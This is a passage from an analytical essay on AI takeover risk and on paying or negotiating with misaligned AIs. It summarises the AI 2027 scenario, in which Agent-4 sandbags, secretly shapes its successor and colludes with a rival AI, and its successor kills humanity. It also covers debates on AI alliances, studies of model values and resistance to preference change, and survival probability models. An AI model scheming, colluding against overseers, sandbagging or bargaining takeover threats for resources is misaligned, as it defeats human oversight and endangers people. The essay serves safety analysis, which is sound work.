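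Trust also matters in this inequality, because a promise the AI doubts adds less to H or A. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* predicts that an AI of about human ability would trust people it can talk to more than a future AI it has never met. It predicts that two existing AIs well above human level would instead trust each other more than people, because they could study each other, agree in secret and perhaps bind themselves by changing their own code. Nobody knows how capable AIs would have to be for this to happen.

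Humans have also given AIs reasons to distrust them. Developers often tell models false things in prompts, so an AI that hears about a deal may suspect a trap. If it admits to being misaligned and the talks fail, the developer keeps that information while the AI forgets the conversation. Redwood suggests that companies promise to pay for the admission itself and never lie in messages carrying a marker that only the company can produce. Companies could also make some payments immediately to build a record of keeping promises.

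The developer has the opposite worry, that an AI with nothing to offer will accept a deal. A model that has read about such deals in its training data might claim to be a schemer when it isn't, or agree to terms and then not know about them in its next task. Training models to confess wouldn't help, because they would learn to call themselves misaligned whether or not it was true. Redwood proposes paying only AIs that turn out to have been scheming and able to help. This protects the developer's money but makes the AI wait longer for its reward, so an impatient AI might refuse.

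### Negotiating with an AI that might win

*Agenda*, a plan for building the institutions needed to trade with partly misaligned AIs, also considers stronger ones. In one example, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over. It tells its developers this and offers not to try if they give it 20% of the resources and agree not to delete it. The developers then reveal defences it didn't know about. Its chance is really 5%, so it accepts a smaller share. Better security therefore makes a takeover harder and reduces the share developers have to offer, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in security.

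In another example, the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and leaves humans 0.1% of the reachable universe only because it might lose. The proposal calls this a catastrophic failure of alignment, but 0.1% would be at least a million times what Greenblatt thinks the AI would give up by preserving Earth.

Redwood is less hopeful about AIs this strong. It expects one with an unlimited appetite for resources to ignore the offer and attempt a takeover unless the payment is enormous.

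Both sides would also have to reveal secrets to agree on terms. *Agenda* suggests that each side appoint an AI delegate. The two delegates would exchange what they knew inside a sealed computer system, publish only their decision and then have their memories wiped. Even the decision would reveal something, since an AI that settled for 5% presumably had weak plans. Humans would also need a loyal delegate as capable as the other side's, and a developer that could build one would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

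A company also could not promise a fifth of the universe, because it has no authority over the rest of humanity. *Agenda* expresses the hope that companies would start with small deals and build a reputation for keeping them. It leaves open how to reward honest bargaining without encouraging AIs to invent threats so that people will offer them something to stop.

### An alliance of AIs and how to break it up

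*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes what might happen if nobody makes such offers. In 2027, an American company called OpenBrain relies on its model Agent-4 for AI research. An older model, Agent-3, helps expose Agent-4 by finding that copies of it do better on some safety tasks after random noise is added to them, as if the noise disrupted an attempt to do badly. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

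In the race ending, they vote 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the American government's trust. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against humans.

Each then convinces its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. After an arms race, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves a mixture of the two AIs' goals, though the governments believe it will serve both nations. In 2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills them, keeping scans of their brains. The creation of Consensus-1 is much like the merger Wei Dai described, except that humans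 help carry it out.

DeepCent-2 had information that could have changed the outcome, and the Chinese government could have offered it a lot in exchange. But neither government suspected its own AI enough to seek such a deal. Deals like those Redwood proposes require people to take seriously the possibility that their own AIs are lying to them.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to send each other English messages that weaker models can read. Researchers question isolated copies from different weeks about the same research. The copies all say the research is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict each other when asked for details. These contradictions give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. By January 2028, OpenBrain has built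 a model that reasons in readable English and has the goals OpenBrain intended.

Humans do better here by cutting communication between AIs, without giving any of them anything in return. The story also suggests a limit to how far AIs could conspire just by reasoning alike. Identical copies can settle on the same simple lie without talking, but they would have to communicate to agree on the details of a complicated one. Both endings are invented, so neither is evidence about whether real AIs would ally.

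### Whether one AI would expose the others

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that defensive technology could make it much harder for AIs to kill everyone than the AI 2027 scenario assumed. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

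The commenter GideonF didn't find this obvious. An AI with two equal rivals might offer to use humanity's resources to defeat them, in return for 80% of the reachable universe. If the three AIs allied instead, it would get only a third. If that alliance were certain to succeed, the AI would still do better with humans if it thought that it and the humans had more than about a 42% chance of winning.

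Thane Ruthenis, who made the common-sense case for an alliance of AIs, answered that humans couldn't enforce the bargain, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. Humans could ask it for tools to check its honesty, but he thinks it would design those tools to exploit errors in human software or reasoning. His objection is strong when the AI must leave humans their share after it has won, but much weaker when humans reward an AI for information they can check immediately.

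Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would all conspire with each other when a single faction could report the rest to humans. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of reporting a plot, three AIs would keep it secret 86% of the time, but twenty would do so only 36% of the time. If all twenty had such similar values and reasoning that they always made the same choice, they would keep it secret 95% of the time. So adding rivals makes a conspiracy harder to hide only if some of them might choose differently from the others.

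Davidson also thinks humans have advantages as partners. They can make offers openly and use courts they intend to keep running. AIs plotting a coup are preparing to lie and break the law, so they have less reason to believe one another. He compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. A few rich people could fund an offer without the consent of all humanity, and an AI with modest wants might not ask for much.

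Finnveden favours offering deals but doesn't expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks it less than 50% likely that humans would make a credible offer of a large share of the future, even if such an offer would work. He also thinks that if AIs far more capable than people all accused each other of treachery, humans might be unable to judge the accusations, because the most persuasive AI might not be the most honest.

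He also thinks AIs could make deals without relying on each other's promises, because each could keep some bargaining power after the takeover. For example, one might control the chip factories and another the power stations. Humans could try to give a friendly AI similar leverage, but Finnveden thinks this would be hard without a government's help, since a few individuals can't grant rights that nobody will reverse. An AI that wanted little might still be satisfied with a large amount of bitcoin.

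Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that humans might not. But he thought some evidence would remain simple enough for people to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a data centre. A careful AI could avoid plans that left such evidence, but it would then have fewer options.

The strength of Davidson's argument depends on how capable the AIs are. While people can still check an accusation, one defector could be enough to stop a plot. Finnveden's points about judging evidence become stronger as AIs become more capable than humans. He also counts giving away much of the universe as a major loss, but this is less serious if the aim is survival, since the people who kept the rest would be alive.

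Kokotajlo doubts that an honest AI would be close enough to the leading AI in capability to help. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race, in which two American competitors are each one month behind OpenBrain. Humans would then have more AIs to approach, but those AIs wouldn't necessarily be trustworthy.

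### What a small share of power is worth

Humans might have only a small share of power by the time these choices arise, but voting theory shows that a small share can matter as much as a much larger one. Suppose two AIs each hold 45% of all power, humans hold 10%, and any group with more than half can defeat the rest. Each AI then needs one ally to win, and either of the other two parties is enough. Humans are therefore as useful to each AI as the other AI is, even though they have less than a quarter of the other AI's power.

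The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to measure this. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, each party's Shapley value here is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival gives the coalition a majority. The three parties can join in six orders, and the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

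Now suppose the shares of power are 55%, 40% and 5%. Every coalition that includes the first party has a majority, and no other coalition does. The first party's Shapley value is therefore 1, and the other two parties' values are 0, even though one of them has 40% of the power. The first party has a decisive strategic advantage, so the others can't bargain with it and gain nothing by joining forces.

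With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, the parties could also outbid each other indefinitely. If the two AIs agree to take half each, humans can offer one of them 60% and keep 40%. The other AI can then offer humans 50%, and so on. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* foresees a bidding war like this but doesn't say where it would end. In this example, it ends only when two parties make an agreement that neither can leave. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code and sign a binding treaty in an hour would have a large advantage over humans who needed months to debate an offer.

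Who can make agreements with whom therefore matters as much as who has the power:

| Who can make agreements | First AI | Second AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two parties | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The AIs with each other, but not with humans | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Humans with either AI, but not the AIs with each other | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Ruthenis expects something like the middle row, and Davidson expects something closer to the first. In the last row, humans do best even though they are the weakest, because every winning coalition needs them. This is a reason to prevent AIs from communicating secretly, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending, while still letting them approach humans.

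The example is more favorable to humans than a real conflict might be. If winning took 60% of all power instead of a bare majority, an AI with 45% could not win by adding the humans' 10%, so humans would be worth nothing as allies. Even if the alliance did win, the AI would still have 45% to the humans' 10%, and no third party would be left to protect the humans. They would therefore need their reward before the victory, or some leverage over the AI afterwards.

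### Evidence from present AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems favour each other's work over that of humans. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. On average, the models picked the item with the model-written description more often than human judges did.

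Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the original records. The models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general, models favored their own text by about two percentage points, small enough to be chance. The experiment would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point advantage.

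The models' preference for AI writing thus seems to extend to text from other companies' models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, showed no extra preference for each other's text either, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Żatuchin found a larger advantage for a model's own text, about 15 points, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues on four models. But the models in that experiment were choosing between sources of information, and a model's own text tended to repeat what that model already believed.

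The models may prefer AI-written text partly because it is better written. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that human research assistants also picked GPT-4's paper abstracts 60% of the time. But the assistants preferred human-written product descriptions, so better writing is a less likely explanation there. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who had written each text. They may have been responding to something other than its authorship.

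If AI assistants come to choose suppliers and business partners, this preference could put people at a real disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence that AIs would form an alliance, because the models gave up nothing by choosing one description over another, and a person could remove most of the disadvantage by having a model write the offer. A better test of whether AIs would side with each other would give agents from competing companies opposing goals, something to lose, and a human willing to outbid the other AI.

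## Do AI systems care about humans, and would that last?

An AI that cares about people needs less additional reason to spare them. V represents this concern in the inequality G + V + T + C > R. Researchers have tried to measure something close to it by having language models choose between outcomes. The models usually choose to save people, but their answers are not a reliable measure of how much they care. Researchers also cannot give a model a decisive strategic advantage in an experiment to see what it would do.

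### How choices become exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair they compared ten times in each order, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter every time. Averaging over both orders counts those answers as a 50–50 split.

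The researchers assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next, around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance that it chooses x over y is then

**P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))**

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a wide gap gives nearly 100%. The researchers looked for the values of μ and σ that best matched each model's choices. If the choices followed no consistent order, no values would match them well. The match improved as models got larger, and in the largest models less than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

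To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

**U = a ln N + b**

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of lives at which their curves give the same utility. If both groups have the same a, that ratio is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. By this method, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It ranked another AI agent's wellbeing below that American's, and above that of only three of the eleven humans in the comparison.

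Mild preferences can produce large exchange rates. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and every σ is 1. A model that picks one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time then has an exchange rate of about ten to one. If it does so 60% of the time, the rate is about two to one.

A model can also rank lives unequally and still care about all of them. The same experiment offered the models money to use as they wished, and Mantas Mazeika later said that they ranked nearly all of these offers at the bottom, below saving lives. This matters more for human survival than the differences between nationalities. An AI that valued American lives at a tenth of Japanese ones would still spare Americans if doing so barely interfered with its other goals.

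### What happens when the question changes

A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist reran part of the experiment and suspected that the models were answering a different question. Asked which state of the world they preferred, they might have been choosing which piece of news they would rather hear. People recover from illness every day, so hearing about one more recovery changes little. Nostalgebraist therefore rewrote the options to state who would die if the model chose each one, and GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker:

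| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Reported by Mazeika and colleagues | Rerun with the original wording | Rerun with the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 20 | About 12 | About 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

In one of nostalgebraist's tests, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini had a 68% chance of choosing $30 for itself over saving a stranger's life. When the $30 option also stated that the stranger would die, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time. Mazeika could not reproduce the first result and said the model chose to save the life every time he tried the question. He replied that he had meant to ask about news, but agreed that the paper should have made this clearer.

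He also said that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one. In the discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, one commenter considered this the most important point in the debate, because an AI that decides who lives or dies will probably think about it first. Another replied that armies and hospitals might use faster models that don't reason for urgent decisions. An AI planning what to do with the Earth would have time to think, so the answers given after reasoning seem more relevant to human survival.

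The evidence of selfishness is weak too. GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years of life for "you" much more than for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less for an AI assistant described in the third person. The model may have been answering as if "you" were a human being when there was no note.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o say it had no preference between lives in eleven countries, and it did so in 100% of comparisons. When they removed that option, the unequal ranking came back. They conclude that the ranking is largely a product of how the question is asked. GPT-4o may instead have a slight preference but have learned to give the even-handed answer when one is available. Either way, the result concerns whether the model values people equally, and gives little evidence of how much it values them.

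Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to models from five developers. Trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. But Mazeika and colleagues found that their models' rankings hardly changed when they used seven different languages, relabelled the options, or added long stretches of unrelated computer code. Both findings could be right, because a model may reliably prefer saving a child to receiving a parrot but give no consistent answer on whether a French life is worth more than a German one.

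A writer called Arctotherium later used a similar method to compare how newer models valued people by race, sex and immigration status. The results again depended on wording. One commenter pointed out that the models valued "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" very differently, although both terms describe the same people. The models may have been responding partly to the tone of the words.

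### Whether stated values stay the same

Even if a model's answers reflect some concern for people, that concern would have to last through long periods of work, further training and eventually the model's own changes to itself. Researchers have tested weaker versions of all three conditions.

Values that come only from an instruction seem to fade. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told two models to be strongly benevolent, or strongly the opposite, at the start of a conversation and didn't repeat the instruction. Over 100 turns, the models drifted towards neutral in both cases, slightly faster when they had been told to be unkind. A developer could repeat the instruction, but nobody would do this for an AI that had escaped control.

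In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters whose values came from a large international survey. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters changed their position after their first two conversations, compared with 6.4% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. But value combinations that were rare in the original sample became more common in every model's final results. Since few characters changed later, most of this shift must have happened at the start. A model can therefore hold steadily to values that differ from the ones it was given, which would be dangerous if developers took the steadiness as a sign that training had worked.

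Values that come from training appear to become more consistent as models improve. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses a psychological scale of ten basic values to compare human values with those of Alibaba's Qwen models. The profiles of older and smaller models were scattered and partly overlapped with those of humans. Newer and larger models formed tight clusters, which the study describes as more rigid and idealised. This could be because the models were acquiring firm values or because they were learning which answers developers like.

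Further training can change these answers considerably. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. They wanted to show that developers can correct bad values, but the same method could remove good ones.

The researchers also told models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. The larger models disliked these reversals more, particularly when the original preference was strong. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that models act to resist such changes. If this dislike became a real motive, it would help an AI's concern for humans last, but it would equally protect indifference or a distorted form of concern from correction.

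The closest experiment to an AI changing itself is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Stroganov gave six models from four developers an empty system prompt, which holds the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model could write new instructions, test them in conversations with a copy of itself and decide when to stop. Some runs had no assigned goal, while in others Stroganov asked the model to make itself happier or better. Across 54 runs, all six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values lasted even in a run with more than 100 rounds of changes, although their wording changed.

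This is encouraging evidence that repeated self-editing doesn't automatically wear values away. But the models could rewrite only their instructions, and their underlying training, which stayed the same, may have kept pulling them back. Stroganov also notes that he measured what the instructions said rather than what the models did. None of the three shared values is concern for humans, so an honest, clear and curious AI could still build factories until the oceans boiled.

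### From nice behaviour to concern

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares distrust good behaviour as evidence of good values, because an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many different reasons. Habits that helped it during training might become goals in their own right. It might acquire traits resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, which people might take as signs of a humane character. Once it was superintelligent, it might pursue its strange version of curiosity without being conscious.

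Their main point is that an AI may treat people differently once it has more options, even if its goal stays the same. For example, suppose a model's goal is to receive approving messages. While it is weak, the best way to get them is to be helpful to users. A much more powerful version could build machines that send it approving messages all day, and would no longer need users. Observers who saw only the weak version would think that it cared about people.

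Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would come to care about people just by reading about such concern. They guess that the human tendency to adopt all sorts of values from others is a quirk of our species, perhaps related to peer pressure and life in tribes. An AI that absorbed values simply because they appeared in its training text might care about Hell as much as Heaven. Even if a young AI did acquire a slight wish for free people to get what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly wouldn't expect that wish to survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and change its own design.

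More hopeful people reply that language models aren't random draws from all possible minds. Paul Christiano's argument that AIs would probably care a little about humans relies partly on their learning from human writing. The same disagreement came up in an online argument about trade with AIs, where one commenter wrote that empathy is a very specific way for one mind to relate to another and would be very hard to specify for an AI. In particular, training would have to distinguish an AI that does what people want from one that only makes people think it does.

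A more hopeful commenter replied that nobody needs to define empathy, because developers train models to imitate humans and the models learn from examples. The commenter was pleasantly surprised by the empathy of models like Anthropic's Claude and saw no reason for it to disappear as models became more intelligent, since people such as Einstein were not more callous than everyone else.

Examples can teach a model things that nobody can define, but they can teach it to want to help people rather than just look helpful only if some of them show the difference. When a model deceives the person judging it and gets a high score, training rewards the wrong motive. This may happen more often as models take on work that is harder for people to check. A model trained to imitate humans is more likely to have some concern for people than a randomly chosen mind, but this argument weakens as developers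 rely more on rewarding results and less on having models copy what people write.

The Einstein comparison is less convincing. Clever and ordinary people inherit much the same emotions, so comparing them can't show what happens when intelligence increases in a mind with a different origin.

Both views predict that models will mostly behave well while people can still correct them. The hopeful side expects better models to understand people's wishes more accurately and to extend kindness to new situations, including when they hold power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to behave differently once it has far more options. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were generally less attracted to outcomes that gave an AI power through force, although a few capable models were exceptions. The hopeful side predicts this trend, but the trend is weak evidence against Yudkowsky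 and Soares's view, because they would expect a capable model to know that people disapprove of AIs seizing power.

### Whether AIs from different developers agree

If all advanced AIs share the same attitude to humans, having a second or third AI adds little to the chance that at least one cares about them. Similar training may well give the AIs correlated values, which tend to be right or wrong together.

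Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they had fitted to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Alibaba and others. More capable models agreed with each other more, even across companies. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it on a general knowledge test and measured how much the five disagreed about each outcome. The correlation between test score and disagreement was −0.98. They suggest that overlapping training data is the cause.

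That correlation probably overstates the trend, since neighbouring groups share most of their models and so can't differ much. Part of the agreement may also come from better models answering more consistently. If two models had identical values but random noise made up half the variation in each one's measured utilities, those utilities would correlate at only 0.5. Reducing the noise to 5% of the variation would raise the correlation to 0.95 without any change in values. Many of the 500 outcomes are also things that nearly anyone would rank in the same order, so close agreement on the whole list could hide large differences over what to do with humans.

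Stroganov's models, which came from four developers, also agreed on stated values but behaved very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop editing themselves in all 18 of their runs. Opus usually stopped within three rounds, saying that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and in the others kept adding material such as advice on calming people in a crisis. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini-3 Pro fell in between. Behavior generally depended more on the model than on the goal it was given.

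Developers can apparently make their models differ on values too, so shared training text doesn't determine every attitude. In Arctotherium's comparison, Grok 4 Fast was the only model that came close to valuing people equally across race and sex, and Arctotherium believes xAI did this on purpose.

The correlation between AI systems' concern for humans is therefore uncertain, but probably well above zero. If concern comes mainly from training on human writing, nearly all models should have some of it. If it comes mainly from the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, it could vary between companies, although they copy each other's methods. Researchers could investigate this by giving models from several companies the same tests before and after the later training.

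### What would count as evidence

A test is useful only if an AI that cares about people would respond differently from one that merely knows what its testers like. If both would behave well in 95% of ordinary conversations, even a million good conversations would not change the odds that the AI cares. But suppose the caring AI would refuse to harm people for its own gain 90% of the time when it thought nobody was watching, and the other AI would refuse only 30% of the time. A single refusal would then triple the odds that the AI cares, raising the probability from 50% to 75% if the two were equally likely beforehand.

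The most informative tests would therefore involve a real sacrifice that the AI thinks nobody will notice. Researchers could give an agent a fixed amount of computing time for a task it wants to complete, and let it give up some of that time to protect strangers. They could then measure the most it would give up, and repeat the test with ten times as much computing time. If that maximum also rose about tenfold, the AI's concern would be growing with its resources, as Ryan Greenblatt's argument requires. If the maximum stayed the same, even vastly greater resources might not make the AI more generous.

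Other tests could look for distorted concern. For example, an AI could offer people a change it thinks would improve them, and researchers could see whether it accepts a refusal or keeps looking for ways around it.

To find out whether concern for humans lasts, developers could train a model for a long time on tasks that don't reward kindness and then repeat the tests. They could also let it choose training data for its successor. A small loss in each generation would not be too alarming. If an AI were willing to spend a hundredth of its resources on humans, and each generation passed on only 90% of that willingness, the share would take 153 generations to fall below a billionth. A sudden loss would be much worse, especially if it came when the model first became able to deceive its overseers.

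Evidence against lasting concern would include a model that treats people worse when it believes nobody is watching, or that becomes less kind the longer it reasons. Capable models may recognise a staged situation, so researchers would also want to examine their internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict a model's preferences from this activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. If it showed that a model ranked people's lives lower whenever it thought it was unobserved, this would be strong evidence that its good behaviour was for show. If the ranking stayed the same through many increases in capability, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction would become harder to defend, though an AI that gained unchecked power would still be choosing how to use it for the first time.

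## How the number and values of rival AIs change the estimate

A second AI might protect humans, but it is also another AI that could kill them. A small probability model can show when the added protection outweighs the added risk. Its inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the arguments fit together and are not forecasts.

Suppose that n AIs with their own goals have escaped human control and together hold all the power. Each has a chance p of caring enough about humans to spare them. With probability c, the AIs share one attitude, so either all of them care or none does. Otherwise, each AI's attitude is independent of the others'. The correlation between any two AIs' attitudes is therefore c. Tests of present models suggest that c is well above zero, but nobody knows what it would be for more advanced models.

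A single AI with all the power spares humans with probability p. If p is 0.2, humans have a 20% chance of surviving one AI. Would they have a better chance with five?

### When one protector is enough

In the first case, one caring AI can buy human survival from the rest. The chance that none of n independent AIs cares is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one cares is

**cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)**

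The other AIs might still refuse the offer, or a war between AIs might kill everyone whatever the protector wanted. If, for example, there is an 80% chance that the others accept and a 70% chance of avoiding such a war, the chance of both is 56%.

| Chance that all five AIs share one attitude | At least one cares | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 14% |

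Four rivals therefore raise the estimate above the 20% for a single AI in the first two rows and lower it in the last. With these inputs, they help when c is below about two thirds. The 14% in the last row is slightly too low, because if all five AIs care, none of them has to be persuaded. Applying the 80% only when the AIs disagree raises the 14% to 16%, which is still below 20%.

Humans' chance of survival in this table can't exceed 56%, however many AIs there are. If a single AI had a 60% chance of sparing humans, adding rivals could only lower that chance. So people who are hopeful about a single AI's values have the least to gain from competition, unless they also expect the competitors to get along.

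A fixed 70% chance of peace also flatters large numbers of AIs, since every extra AI is one more that could start a war. Suppose instead that each pair of AIs has the same independent chance of a ruinous conflict. Five AIs make ten pairs, so a chance of about 3.5% per pair gives the same 70%. With c at zero and the same 80% chance of acceptance, the results are:

| Number of AIs | At least one cares | No ruinous conflict | Humans survive |
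|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 81% | 38% |
| 5 | 67% | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 14% |

The estimated chance of human survival is highest with four AIs and slightly lower with five. Each additional AI raises the chance that at least one will protect humans by less than the previous one did, but adds more possible wars.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simpler thought experiment to argue for having many AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will share humanity's values, which they think is probably safer. But that second estimate assumes the AIs' values are independent. With a hundred AIs and c at 0.5, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 55%, because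 half the time either all of them are aligned or none are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that if the AIs were likely to fight a long war, humans might be safer with only one.

### When one destroyer is enough

Now suppose that any one AI can destroy the human habitat and that nobody stops it. Humans then survive only if every AI holds back, and the chance of that is

**cp + (1 − c)pⁿ**

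With five AIs and p still at 0.2, this probability is 0.03% if their attitudes are independent, 10% if c is 0.5 and 18% if c is 0.9. Correlation raises the estimate here, although it greatly lowered it in the first case, because five AIs with the same attitudes are no more dangerous than one. Adding rivals can never raise the estimate above the 20% for a single AI in this case.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. He points out that it would happen anyway if a few others wanted it, unless the AIs coordinated or someone fought to prevent it. He also thinks that a large number of escaped AIs makes it more likely that one of them would gain from killing a great many people, for example with a pandemic. It might do so in a failed takeover attempt.

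An AI could also destroy the habitat by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take an important step alone, the group takes the step too often if each follows its own judgement. Suppose five kind AIs are considering a project that would ruin the climate, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that discourages agents from acting alone. If the five AIs went ahead only when a majority judged the project safe, the risk would fall to under 1%.

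Most real situations would probably lie between one protector and one destroyer. If two caring AIs could stop the other three from wrecking the planet, humans would need two protectors. The table gives the chance of having enough, before any allowance for refusals or war:

| How many of the five must care | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 44% | 25% |
| Two | 26% | 23% | 21% |
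| Three | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| Four | 0.7% | 10% | 18% |
| Five | 0.03% | 10% | 18% |

Five independent AIs are still slightly safer than one if two caring AIs are needed, but much more dangerous if three are needed. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge hopes that good AIs could restrain bad ones, which depends on a large enough proportion of them being good. Adding independent AIs makes that more likely only if p is high. With a hundred of them, a caring majority is almost certain if p is 0.8 and almost impossible if p is 0.2.

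If c is zero, humans have a 38% chance of surviving with five AIs when one protector is enough, and almost no chance when one destroyer is enough. Someone unsure which case applies should prefer five AIs to one only if they put the chance that one destroyer is enough below about 47%.

### How much power the protector needs

If sparing humans takes few resources and AIs keep their agreements, even a weak protector might be enough to save them. A more powerful one could offer more, but it wouldn't need to. In the earlier example, a rival with a tenth of all resources could offer the holder about twelve times what it would lose by sparing humans, while giving up only a billionth of its own share.

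Without reliable agreements, the protector may have to defend humans by force. Suppose the AIs that care about humans fight those that don't, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power. One protector among five equally powerful AIs then wins 20% of the time, and two win 40% of the time. On average, a proportion p of the AIs care, however many there are and however correlated their attitudes, so humans' overall chance of being on the winning side is p. If p is 20%, five AIs give humans the same 20% chance as one, before accounting for any damage from the war.

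Rivals in this model therefore help only by making deals. The estimate depends heavily on the 80% chance of acceptance, which assumes that the other AIs accept or refuse as a group. If each AI could wreck the planet alone, the protector would have to win over every indifferent AI separately. If each has an independent 80% chance of accepting, and c is zero, humans' chance of survival falls from 38% to 22%. More rivals would also mean more AIs that could hold out for a better offer. This matters little while the protector can offer many times what is needed, but it matters more if an industrial race means that sparing humans requires a large sacrifice.

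### Where the main views fit

Because p has such a large effect, people can agree on the formula and still disagree about whether rivals would help. The next table assumes that one protector is enough and that c is 0.5. Five AIs are better for humans than one if the chance that the others accept the protection and avoid ruinous conflict is higher than the value in the last column.

| Chance that one AI spares humans | Whose view it represents | At least one of five cares | Acceptance and peace must be likelier than |
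|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Yudkowsky and Soares, with an invented figure for "near zero" | Three in a million | 33% |
| 10% | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example | 25% | 39% |
| 50% | The lowest chance of slight concern that Christiano would accept | 73% | 68% |
| 68% | Greenblatt's chance that a small motive exists and suffices | 84% | 81% |

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a thousand AIs would be no better than one if they all cared about slightly different strange things. They allow that if developers could make one AI in ten good, humans might get a tenth of the universe by building a great many and hoping the good ones struck a deal. A tenth would be far more than humans need to survive. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers can hit such a narrow target 10% of the time. If the chance p that any one AI cares about humans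 is one in a million, a thousand independent AIs would give only a 0.1% chance that at least one cares.

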